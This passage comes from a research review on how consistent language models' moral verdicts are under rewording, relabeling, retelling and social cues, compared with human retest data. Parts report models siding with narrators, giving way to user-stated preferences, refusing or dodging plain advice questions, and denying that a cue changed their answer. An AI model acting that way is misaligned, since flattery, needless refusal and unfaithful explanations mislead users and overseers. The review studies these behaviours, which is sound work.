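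The evaluation prompt changed in both retellings. The methods section says in one place that the instructions were identical for every version of a post, and in another that they were tailored to each format. The prompts in the appendix support the second description. For the original posts, the prompt names the forum and uses its labels, such as YTA ("You're the Asshole") and NAH ("No Assholes Here"). For the retellings, it doesn't mention the forum and uses labels like "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". Calling someone an asshole is harsher than saying they were at fault, so a model could take the same view of a quarrel and still choose a different label. The forum's vocabulary may also lead a model to follow the forum's habits, including its tendency to side with the narrator.

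Comparing the two retellings directly would be a better test, because their labels are nearly the same. The six-point gap between their flip rates doesn't provide that comparison, since each rate measures how often the verdict changes from the one on the original post. Given those rates, the verdicts on the two retellings could differ in anywhere from 6% to 49% of cases.

Separate evidence suggests that labels alone can affect models' answers. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, had models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the exercise with altered prompts. When they changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 3.1 70B changed 19.8% of its choices. This result comes from an older model and involves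 car crashes rather than Reddit disputes, but it is close to the 21.3% for the first-person retelling. I would not attribute most of the 24.3% to the narrator until someone holds the labels fixed.

### Can formatting flip nearly every verdict?

The flip rates of 98% in Oh and Demberg's tables are little evidence about moral judgment, because they come from a model that picked a label regardless of what it stood for. Under the original prompt, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, nearly always chose the first option, "Case 1". When the options had letters and the instructions forbade any reply starting with "I", it always chose the second, "(B)". As a result, 96.8% of its answers changed, whereas random guessing would have changed only half. That is the highest rate in their simplest comparison, between one altered prompt and the original. The same model's rates of 98% and 99% come from a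 looser count, in which any disagreement among three prompts is a flip.

A model's fixed preference for one label can also look like a moral preference. In Takemoto's material, Case 1 spared pets about three times as often as it spared humans, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets. Oh and Demberg corrected this by balancing the options.

Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in Oh and Demberg's formatting tests, did much better. Altered prompts flipped an average of 16.4% of its choices with "Case" labels and 25.4% with letters. Each choice had 15 chances to change, and 12.6% stayed the same under all 16 prompts. Flips spread at random over the dilemmas would have left only about 2% unchanged, so the flips must have clustered on particular dilemmas. Oh and Demberg ran the models at temperature 0.6, so answers could vary between runs, and they did not report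 how often choices flipped when the prompt stayed the same. The mildest edit, putting two vertical bars between sections of the prompt, flipped 10.9% of choices, and much of that could be noise.

They concluded that the models can't reason about moral dilemmas, but part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. When the potential victims differed only in sex, Llama 3.1 70B's choices were inconsistent across three prompts 70% of the time, close to the 75% expected from random picking. However, someone who thinks the victims' sex shouldn't matter would also have to pick at random. When the choice was between humans and pets, the model's choices were inconsistent only 16% of the time.

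Their control test is more telling because it involves no dilemma. One option kills pedestrians and the other spares them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99.4% of the time with "Case" labels, even when Case 2 came before Case 1, but only 79.2% of the time when (B) was listed before (A). The pattern-matching view can explain errors on such an easy question, but the uncertainty view cannot. Oh and Demberg suggest that models may not have seen this order in training. The model may also have recognized the better outcome but written the wrong letter, in which case the error would not be a moral one.

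### What the telling of a story reveals

Even when the labels stay the same, a change of narrator could give a model a legitimate reason to change its verdict. People describing their own quarrels choose what to include, and a careful listener takes that into account. Narrators like these also report their own intentions, which an outsider could only guess at. A neutral third-person account makes the same claims sound like established fact.

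If models made that allowance, they should be harder on people who tell their own story. The retellings moved 1,852 verdicts towards blaming the main person and 1,254 towards clearing them, so if anything the models had been slightly kinder to the original posters. This count combines both retellings and has the same problem with labels.

Having each side tell the story is a more direct test. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a base model sided with the narrator from both perspectives in 45.3% of cases. That is partly excusable if the two accounts contain different facts, but a good adviser would mention having heard only one side. After further training, reordering the options changed 6.6% of the model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%, but it still sided with both narrators 44.0% of the time. Sensitivity to layout and siding with the narrator therefore seem to be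 separate problems.

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested the narrower effect of pronouns and gender by measuring how often nine models gave the wrong label across 27 linguistic variants of the same sentences. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost never labeled fair sentences "unfair", but they often labeled unfair sentences "fair". Pronouns alone might be expected to cause errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests that the models were already inclined to say "fair".

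Rewriting a story can also change its facts by accident. In a dispute over a gaming chair that a narrator's ex had handed over, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's third-person version changes the "ex" to "their partner". Two people checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that the central conflict had survived in every one. But one found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. Their agreement rate implies that they flagged only one post in common, so small changes like these are evidently easy to miss.

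In the study's main example, a man's girlfriend has suffered severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks if she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it. She tells him she feels judged and could no longer come to him if she became anxious. His post ends by asking whether he is the asshole for questioning her decision. Three of the models said nobody was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. Gemini then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and the three models that had blamed nobody switched to blaming him.

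The narrator is the same in both versions, so this example illustrates a persuasive cue, not a change in point of view. The new line does make him seem less considerate, because he is now sure he did nothing wrong even after hearing how his girlfriend felt. But the models' explanations criticized what he did in the kitchen, which is the same in both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic" and accused him of overstepping boundaries, which would have been just as true when he ended with a question. The uncertainty view can explain why a single sentence changed the models' judgments, since the case was close to begin with. It doesn't explain as well why three models moved in the same direction. Simple flattery can't explain that either, since they moved against the view he had just expressed.

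### Giving reasons first

The experiments on answer format used 1,200 posts, but the flip rates in the last three rows of the table come from the 100 that were unaltered, so each model's figure could be off by as much as ten percentage points. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts, because the sample contains equal numbers of each verdict that GPT-4.1 had given. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts change least often. For the two milder format changes, the figures don't establish Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's claim that answer format had a larger effect than anything else they varied.

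Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Some of these flips could be due to the explanation itself, since a model that writes it first can draw on it when producing the verdict. The share of verdicts that blamed only one side fell slightly, from 71.0% to 67.2%, so most of the changes must have cancelled out.

The other mild change moved the instructions into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Models changed 22.5% of their verdicts on average, but GPT-4.1 changed 39% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 11%, which may not be far above Claude's noise floor on this more difficult sample. The printed instructions differ between the two places, although the study describes them as identical. The system prompt has shorter definitions of the verdicts and omits the phrase "Shit happens" from the definition of a quarrel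 in which nobody is to blame. The explanation-first prompt keeps the long definitions, so it is the cleaner test.

### Asking for advice instead of a verdict

In the free-form test, the models received only the post, with no instructions or labels. Of the study's formats, this is the closest to how people use chatbots. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then sorted the replies into the five verdicts. By this count, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

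Part of the drop occurred because about 21% of replies offered advice or a summary without saying who was at fault, although the posts usually asked that. About 34% gave a different verdict from the one the model had given when it had to choose. The 55% is the sum of these two figures, but only the 34% are flips in the ordinary sense. The fifth category also changed meaning, from too little information in the structured formats to any reply without a judgment in the free-form test.

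The classifier, GPT-4.1-mini, is a serious source of error. Two people independently sorted 59 of the free-form replies, deliberately chosen to include many ambiguous ones. They agreed on 67.8%, while the classifier agreed with one of them on 47.5% and with the other on 55.9%. It found no verdict in 40% of the replies, compared with 15% to 19% for the human raters. Errors this frequent could produce many apparent flips even if the models' opinions never changed, so the 34% deserves little weight.

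The fall in blame is more certain. Even if every reply in the "no verdict" group had really blamed the narrator, the share blaming the narrator would rise from 9.2% to about 30%, still below 38.2%. The classifier also agreed well with the human raters on the simpler question of whether a reply held the narrator at least partly to blame. In addition, 775 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, while only 100 moved the other way.

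Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to the role the instructions give the model. The structured prompt addresses the model as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas and requires a ruling. Without that prompt, models mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions. The accommodation view predicts this, since the facts stayed the same and only the task changed. A friend who hears about a quarrel may reasonably talk about how to apologize without first saying who was wrong, so the change is not necessarily a fault. But a model's benchmark verdicts are a poor guide to what it will tell someone who simply describes their problem.

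Requests for advice can also make a model stop answering. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, gave several OpenAI models the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When the prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes only 14% of the time. It rarely said no, and in 69% of its replies it refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o said yes 99% of the time. Himmelreich attributes the refusals and unclear answers to safety training that reacts to requests for advice. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o said yes every time when the prompt described the scenario instead of just naming it.

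An act can be permissible without being what one should do, so the two questions are not quite equivalent, although Himmelreich treats them that way. In the footbridge version, where the only way to save the five is to push someone to their death, GPT-4o-mini almost never said that the user should push, but it said 92% of the time that pushing was permissible. Those answers are logically consistent, though they may not reflect a considered position. On the trolley problem, the same model said "yes" even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in which models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes".

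Himmelreich also found that the answers changed between dates. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes to it only 14% of the time, although its answers were stable within each session. OpenAI may have changed the safety filters that operate outside the model. Rerunning a question several times in one afternoon would not reveal such a shift. Researchers who collected the original verdicts one week and the reworded ones the next could easily mistake the shift for an effect of the wording.

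## Agreement and ambiguity as predictors of stability

When Oh and Demberg reformatted their self-driving car dilemmas, models changed their answers on some dilemmas but not on others. A plausible explanation is that models keep their answers where people agree about the verdict and change them where people disagree. This would suggest that models can distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

Testing this guess requires distinguishing three kinds of agreement: agreement among people (*consensus*), agreement among models, and a single model's agreement with itself over repeated runs (self-consistency). All three are present on the question of whether to poison a colleague. On harder questions, one kind can occur without the others. For example, five models might each repeat its own verdict on every run and still contradict one another.

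### A survey of clear and unclear cases

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 scenarios they called low-ambiguity and 680 they called high-ambiguity. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers asked each question in six forms (three phrasings, each with the options in both orders) and sampled five or ten answers per form at temperature 1.

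Most models strongly preferred the commonsense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and gave divided answers in the high-ambiguity ones, as the uncertainty view predicts. But the study didn't measure how much people agreed on the high-ambiguity scenarios. Three annotators judged each low-ambiguity scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios without a clearly better option. For the high-ambiguity set, they wrote 100 scenarios, had an OpenAI model generate more like them, and removed duplicates and incoherent examples. The study therefore shows that models varied more on questions designed to be hard, which is weaker than showing that they varied more where people disagree.

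Divided answers can also come from the wording. Suppose a model always helps the mother when the options are labeled A and B, and always refuses when the prompt asks it to compare the two actions. Its pooled answers split evenly, just like those of a model that splits evenly under every wording. Scherrer and colleagues distinguished these cases by measuring entropy within each question form as well as differences between forms. Three small OpenAI models that had seemed uncertain even about clear cases answered consistently within each form but gave contradictory answers between forms. Some small models from Google and BigScience did vary within a single form. The researchers also recorded an even split whenever a model gave no valid answer to a form, so some of the apparent uncertainty may be a failure to answer.

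Seven models, including GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, which were among the strongest of the time, were much less divided on the high-ambiguity scenarios, splitting about 80–20 on average. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models also tended to prefer the same options, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair, and all four refused to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had taught these models to favor one option. That would count against the uncertainty view if the questions were evenly balanced. But without a poll, there is no way to tell whether the models were too sure, because four in five people might also have refused.

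### When models agree with each other

More recent models give firm verdicts but sometimes disagree with each other. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, three times each. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. The other 21 included variants of the footbridge case, torture in a ticking-bomb case, and editing human embryos.

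However, the models rarely changed their verdicts between runs. In any one configuration, the verdict varied over the three runs on at most seven of the 100 scenarios. Even if all seven were among the 21 disputed ones, the model gave the same answer every time on at least 14 of those. Each model also kept its verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. Three runs will usually miss a verdict that a model gives one time in ten, and Madur ran three of the models at temperature zero, which can hide a near-tie. Still, a dispute between models does not guarantee that any one of them wavers.

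Madur describes agreement on the 21 scenarios as near chance, which overstates how much the models disagreed. These scenarios qualified only because at least one model dissented, so none could show full agreement. Five models form ten pairs, and on average 5.4 of those pairs agreed. A 4–1 split leaves six pairs in agreement and a 3–2 split leaves four, so about 15 of the 21 scenarios must have had a single dissenter, and one dissenter, however firm, is weak evidence that a question is close.

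Agreement among models may not protect a verdict from pressure either. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, that experts or most people favored a particular answer. When models had started with the benchmark's answer and the message favored the other one, they changed 37.1% of their moral verdicts. The rate was only slightly lower, at 34.3%, on questions where at least seven of the nine models had started with the same answer.

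That result is hard to interpret because the models' initial answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4o scored 48.6%. Such a low score from a capable model suggests a problem with the format. For example, if several models favored the letter A, they would often agree and still score about 50%, provided half the correct answers were A. The questions the models agreed on may therefore not have been the clear ones.

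### Which Reddit verdicts flip

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether a model's self-consistency predicts its flips. For 200 of their Reddit dilemmas, they asked each model the unchanged question 15 times and calculated the normalized entropy of its verdicts. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, so both nearly always repeated themselves. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 0.093 and DeepSeek V3 0.157. When the researchers altered the dilemmas, verdicts flipped more often on those with higher entropy.

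The strength of this relationship is unclear, because the correlations are 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract but 0.23 to 0.49 in the body. The lower figures are safer to use, since the researchers explain in the body how they obtained them. They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so that a single odd verdict could not raise both numbers. Even at a correlation of 0.49, entropy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in flips.

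A bigger problem is that entropy would predict flips even if the alterations did nothing, in which case the flip rate would equal the noise floor. If a model divides its answers between two verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 means a split of about 65–35, and two runs will disagree about 45% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). At the same entropy, they will disagree just under 30% of the time if the minority answers are spread evenly over the other four verdicts. The table compares these figures with the flip rates that van Nuenen and Sachdeva's statistical model predicts.

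| Normalized entropy | Flips expected if the alteration did nothing | Predicted flips after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% to 3% | 15% to 25% |
| 0.4 | 28% to 45% | 35% to 55% |

A model's own randomness could produce most or all of the flips on dilemmas where its answers already vary, but the alterations must have added at least 12 percentage points to the flip rate where its answers are steady. Entropy predicts flips largely because entropy and the flip rate both measure this variation. The alterations may have influenced answers to the steady dilemmas just as much as answers to the others.

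Stability also varies with the type of verdict. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, and verdicts that everyone was at fault flipped 50.6%. The rate was 29.8% when the model had blamed only the narrator and 8.9% when it had blamed only the other person. (One passage gives 30.2% for "nobody at fault", but that is also Qwen's flip rate for retold stories, so it may be a copying error.) Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take the pattern as a sign that the less common verdicts involve genuine moral ambiguity.

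Base rates could produce part of this pattern, because 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed only the other person. Suppose that after an alteration a model sometimes draws a verdict at random in its usual proportions. The new verdict would differ from the original 44.4% of the time if the original blamed only the other person, and nearly every time if the original was very rare. Rare verdicts would then flip up to 2.25 times as often as the most common one. But "nobody at fault" verdicts reportedly flip about six times as often as "other at fault" verdicts, so base rates can't be the whole explanation.

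The exact rates are hard to trust, though, because they don't fit the study's other figures. If 55.6% of verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time and nearly all the rest flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall flip rate would be at least 18%, but the study reports 12.4%. Verdicts against the narrator flipped 42.3% of the time after the two retellings and about 9% of the time after the other nine alterations, which averages to about 15%, half the reported 29.8%. Verdicts blaming the other person are still probably the most stable, since they also changed least across the study's four answer formats (40.5%, against about 80% for each of the other three verdicts).

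Shared blame may also be fragile simply because it lies between two other verdicts. A model that blames both people needs only a small shift in either direction to blame only one of them. Some of these flips leave the main advice intact. Across all the alterations to the stories, 42.0% of flips did not change whether the narrator was blamed. The share was 72% for GPT-4.1 but 22% for Qwen.

On dilemmas where at least one model flipped, agreement among models rose by 1.8 percentage points, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to outliers moving towards the majority. Rerunning the original questions might have had a similar effect, because a model that gives an unusual verdict by chance will probably give a more common one next time.

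### Why close calls flip

Close calls would flip more often even if models were equally susceptible to pressure on every question. The strength of a push is easiest to compare in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 55%, which is 0.20 in log-odds. A push of 0.5 log-odds against that option lowers its probability to 43% (−0.30), so the model now favors the other option. If the probability had started at 95% (2.94), the same push would have lowered it only to 92% (2.44). A researcher who records only which option the model favors would see the first answer change and the second stay the same, even though the push was identical.

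| Preference before | After a push of 0.5 | After a push of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 29% |
| 70% | 59% | 44% |
| 80% | 71% | 57% |
| 95% | 92% | 86% |

The last column uses the average size of the shift that Blandfort and colleagues measured in life-or-death choices between groups. A shift of that size is enough to overturn any preference below about 75%.

Any system with a cut-off changes its verdicts most easily on close cases, whether or not it understands morality. For example, a program could count the harsh and kind words in a Reddit post and blame the narrator if the harsh words outnumber the kind ones. One extra harsh word would change its verdict only on posts where the counts were nearly level. People might well disagree about those same posts, since a quarrel with faults on both sides is likely to attract mixed language. The program would seem sensibly firm on clear cases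 and unsure about hard ones, as the uncertainty view predicts, even though it was only counting words. The accommodation view fits equally well, because a model that flatters users but has mild opinions of its own would also give way most often on close questions.

In Blandfort and colleagues' life-or-death task, the size of the shift caused by irrelevant cues, measured in log-odds, was only weakly related to the strength of the model's initial preference. Strong preferences therefore seem to have survived mainly because they started further from the point where the answer changes. There is little sign that irrelevant cues had less influence when models had a clear favorite. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one artificial task with highly variable results.

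### Even splits that are not indifference

Blandfort and colleagues tested whether an even split between two answers means that a model finds them equally good. In their influence audit, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they compared the model's answers for each choice with no cue, with a cue favoring option A, and with a matching cue favoring option B. The cues included a user's preference, a survey result, and examples in which one group was always saved.

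In the researchers' hypothetical example, a model saves young people over old people 60% of the time. A cue favoring the young raises this to 80%, while the matching cue favoring the old lowers it only to 55%. In log-odds, the first cue moves the model by 0.98 and the second by only 0.20. A model picking between equal options should respond about equally to both cues.

Models that seemed neutral were often easier to influence in one direction than the other. In the life-or-death task, models responded significantly more to influence in one direction in 44.4% of the conditions where they had no detectable initial preference. The figure was 39.3% on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. After a correction for the large number of statistical tests, these figures became 43.0% and 28.6%. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, showed no detectable preference between saving men and saving women. Telling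 it that it was male had no effect, but telling it that it was female made it save women 99% of the time.

The figure of about 40% applies to choices between social groups and may not extend to ordinary moral advice. On DailyDilemmas, which asks about everyday situations such as whether to play a football match while injured, models responded unevenly in only 8.8% of the neutral conditions, or 3.4% after correction. The comparison isn't exact, because the cues there named values such as courage instead of groups, and initial neutrality was harder to define. Models still responded to these cues, switching 24.7% of the time when their initial choice went against the value in the cue, but only 3.8% of the time when it already fitted.

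An even split between men and women in the life-or-death task may not mean that the model was uncertain, because an average over many questions can't show uncertainty about any one of them. Each group had between one and ten members, and men and women were the larger group equally often. A model that always saved more people would therefore save men and women equally often, while being certain about every choice except the ties. The models behaved roughly this way, choosing the larger group 82% of the time without extended reasoning.

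It can be reasonable for a model to respond more to one cue than to its opposite. BBQ includes questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people behaved badly, and the researchers removed the option of saying "unknown". Without a cue, models chose the low-income person for negative descriptions 68% of the time. A cue towards the high-income person lowered this to 49%, while a cue towards the low-income person raised it only to 71%. If a model has to answer, it seems good for it to resist cues towards a stereotype more than cues away from it.

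Among the statistically significant shifts, 17.7% in the life-or-death task and 10.5% on BBQ went in the opposite direction from the cue. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of these. By default it saved the old 42% of the time, but it favored the young more strongly when the user stated a preference for either group, which simple flattery can't explain. When the researchers later asked about a sample of these reversals, 78% of the time the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. A model's account of why it changed its answer is therefore poor evidence about the cause.

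### Do models waver where people disagree?

Testing the guess about consensus requires directly comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments on it, then compared the share of the model's answers that found the behavior acceptable with the share of human judgments that did.

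Models' judgments were close to people's where consensus was high. Where people were almost evenly split, the share for GPT models differed from the human share by 0.34 on average. The gap would be about 0.5 for a model that always gave the same verdict and zero for one that split like the commenters. A gap of 0.34 corresponds to an 84–16 split, close to the 80–20 splits of the strongest models in 2023. These models, which newer ones have since replaced, were therefore far more consistent than the commenters on divisive questions, though not completely rigid.

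The gap widens partly because of how it is measured. A model that always gives the majority verdict will differ from people by 0.05 when 95% of them agree and by 0.5 when they are evenly divided, so the gap would grow even if the model were equally firm on every question. The models' usual default to "acceptable" in the most divisive cases is more revealing, because the closeness of the split alone doesn't explain it. They may have leaned this way because the person asking was the one whose behavior was at issue, as the accommodation view would suggest. Another possible reason is that the models and the commenters read different texts. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to reduce the chance that models had memorized them, and retelling can change verdicts.

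A crowd is also an odd standard for a single adviser. Thirty commenters disagree because they are different people, though each might give the same verdict every time. *Who Gets the Kidney? (2025)* found that models also tend to settle on one recommendation in organ allocation, and it defends the comparison for settings where one system answers the same question repeatedly. Such repetition is a good reason to want a model to vary its answers, or at least acknowledge that people disagree. But a model with steady answers could still be torn, like Alice choosing between a meal and bed nets.

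Even when most people agree on a moral question, a model may not share their verdict. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models with Reddit commenters on whether people should leave their relationships. The gap between human and model advice grew from 0.17 on posts where at least half the comments favored leaving to 0.34 where at least 80% did. Models that were equally cautious about every relationship would produce this pattern. The comparison covers what models advised, not how often their advice changed, but it means that a model's firm answer on a clear case may be wrong by the commenters' standards.

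The most direct test of whether entropy follows human disagreement comes from a related task, labeling the emotions in a text. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) calculated the entropy of people's labels and of models' labels for each text. The correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models. An older and much simpler model trained on human emotion labels reached 0.47, so the texts evidently contained clues to where people would disagree. The general-purpose models' answers reflected few of those clues. Moral verdicts could be different, since arguments about right and wrong are probably more common in training data than arguments about which emotion a sentence expresses.

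How much a model's answers vary also depends heavily on the model. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave trolley-type dilemmas to 32 open models and found that confidence varied more between models than within the moral dimensions they tested. They concluded that a model's uncertainty mainly reflects its architecture and training. The Reddit results are consistent with this, since DeepSeek's average entropy was nearly four times GPT-4.1's on the same 200 dilemmas. Models with different average entropies could still agree about which dilemmas are hardest. But an entropy of 0.15 would be ordinary for DeepSeek and unusually high for GPT-4.1, so entropy is a poor measure of how close a question is unless one knows how much that model's answers normally vary.

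## Whether people waver on the same questions

If models change their moral answers because the reasons are closely balanced, they should waver on the questions where thoughtful people waver. The uncertainty view loses support if models waver where people don't, or never waver where people do. Testing this requires measuring how often one person gives a different verdict when asked the same moral question again, which is the human counterpart to the noise floor.

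### Asking the same people again

To measure whether people waver, psychologists have mostly used *sacrificial dilemmas*, such as the trolley problem, in which saving some people means sacrificing someone else. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2016), Erik Helzer and colleagues asked people for yes-or-no verdicts on five of these dilemmas, then asked again at least eight days later. The correlation between people's average answers on the two occasions was 0.66, so those who approved of more sacrifices the first time tended to do so again. The correlation doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed.

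In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked whether someone should cause one death to save five in each, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not"). They asked the same people again about a week later. Between these two rounds, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, which reverses the verdict. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

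| Dilemma | Verdicts reversed, first to second round | Second to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 8% | 6% |
| Footbridge | 10% | 7% |
| Baby | 12% | 10% |
| Expedition | 16% | 15% |
| Shark | 16% | 17% |
| Gas | 20% | 16% |

Answers were steadiest on the same three dilemmas both times, so steadiness seems to depend partly on the dilemma. The steadiest was Transplant, in which a surgeon can kill one person and use the organs to save five. The few people who reversed their verdict on it moved by an average of 4.6 points on the seven-point scale. A change that large looks more like a misreading than a close call, so the human noise floor probably includes some mistakes.

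Few of the reversals seem to have come from reflection. A change of mind for good reasons should usually last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the third. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) compared clear cases with contested ones. In the larger of its studies, 52 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled. On the three clear cases, where more than 99% of answers favored the same patient, people made their own usual choice at least 99% of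 the time. On the three contested cases, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. These averages and their spread imply that two answers by the same person would differ about 1% to 2% of the time on a clear case and 17% to 20% of the time on a contested one.

The uncertainty view predicts this pattern for an agent that weighs reasons. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to characteristics such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. On the contested cases, people were less consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal (a correlation of 0.43). That figure is partly circular, because the repeated answers helped to determine the weights. Carelessness doesn't explain the inconsistency well, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

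The subject matter may make less difference. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about general moral attitudes. The evidence over much longer periods concerns groups. In *Is utilitarian sacrifice becoming more morally permissible?*, Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018) asked a panel to judge several dilemmas again after eight years. They found no overall change, although individual reversals could have cancelled each other out.

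### Changing the words and the order

Retests repeat the same question, whereas most tests of models change it. In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill published a test of people that also changed the question. They described throwing the switch in the trolley problem either as saving the five people on the main track or as causing the death of the one on the side track. Both descriptions were accurate, but people agreed more with throwing the switch when the wording mentioned saving.

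Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from such effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of familiar dilemmas in different orders. The order affected all three groups by similar amounts, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study in 2015, philosophers who said they had already held a stable opinion on the issue were just as susceptible as the rest.

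That result counts against relying on people's reports of their own conviction, but other evidence is more favorable. In *On Intuitional Stability*, Jennifer Cole Wright (2010) found that people had some awareness of which of their intuitions were stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't measure confidence. Together, the studies suggest that people's verdicts are steadier when one option is much better by their own standards, but that feeling settled on a topic doesn't guarantee a steady verdict.

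Two reviews estimate how large framing effects are. Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) concluded that about 80% of the judgments in the studies she examined would have been the same under either framing. She was replying to Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable. Kelsey McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments in which researchers described the same outcomes positively or negatively. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after they corrected for publication bias.

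Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided on a case. An effect of 0.50 would produce about 60% approval under one wording and 40% under the other, so at least 20% of people would answer differently. With the corrected effect, approval would be about 54% and 46%, and at least 9% would answer differently. The true share could be higher, because when each wording goes to a different group, people who would move in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a related objection to these designs in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, which tested four kinds of framing on the same people.

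*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people in which the ranking of two actions could also reverse depending on how researchers asked for the judgment. People therefore share the models' general weakness, and the comparison depends on which changes affect people and which affect models.

### Answering "no" to opposite questions

One change in wording seems to affect models but not people. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer no both when asked whether the person would leave the call to help and when asked whether the person would stay on the call rather than help.

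The example illustrates a finding from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all since replaced by newer models. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 questions about cooperation. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger tendency than people to favor doing nothing, which is called *omission bias*. A second study, with 474 people, compared logically equivalent wordings of the same question. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so they reversed their advice when the wording changed, while people did not. Dolan reports that the models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

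The preference for inaction can be a moral position, since many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The bias towards "no" can lead a model to contradict itself, as when it says "no" to both leaving and staying. Close calls alone wouldn't explain why the contradictions lean towards "no", or why people facing the same dilemmas don't show the same bias.

Both biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues found them in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without that training or in one trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that learning from human writing does not inevitably produce the "no" bias.

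Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that the bias involves no shift in moral judgment. The paper describes such effects with a formula:

$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

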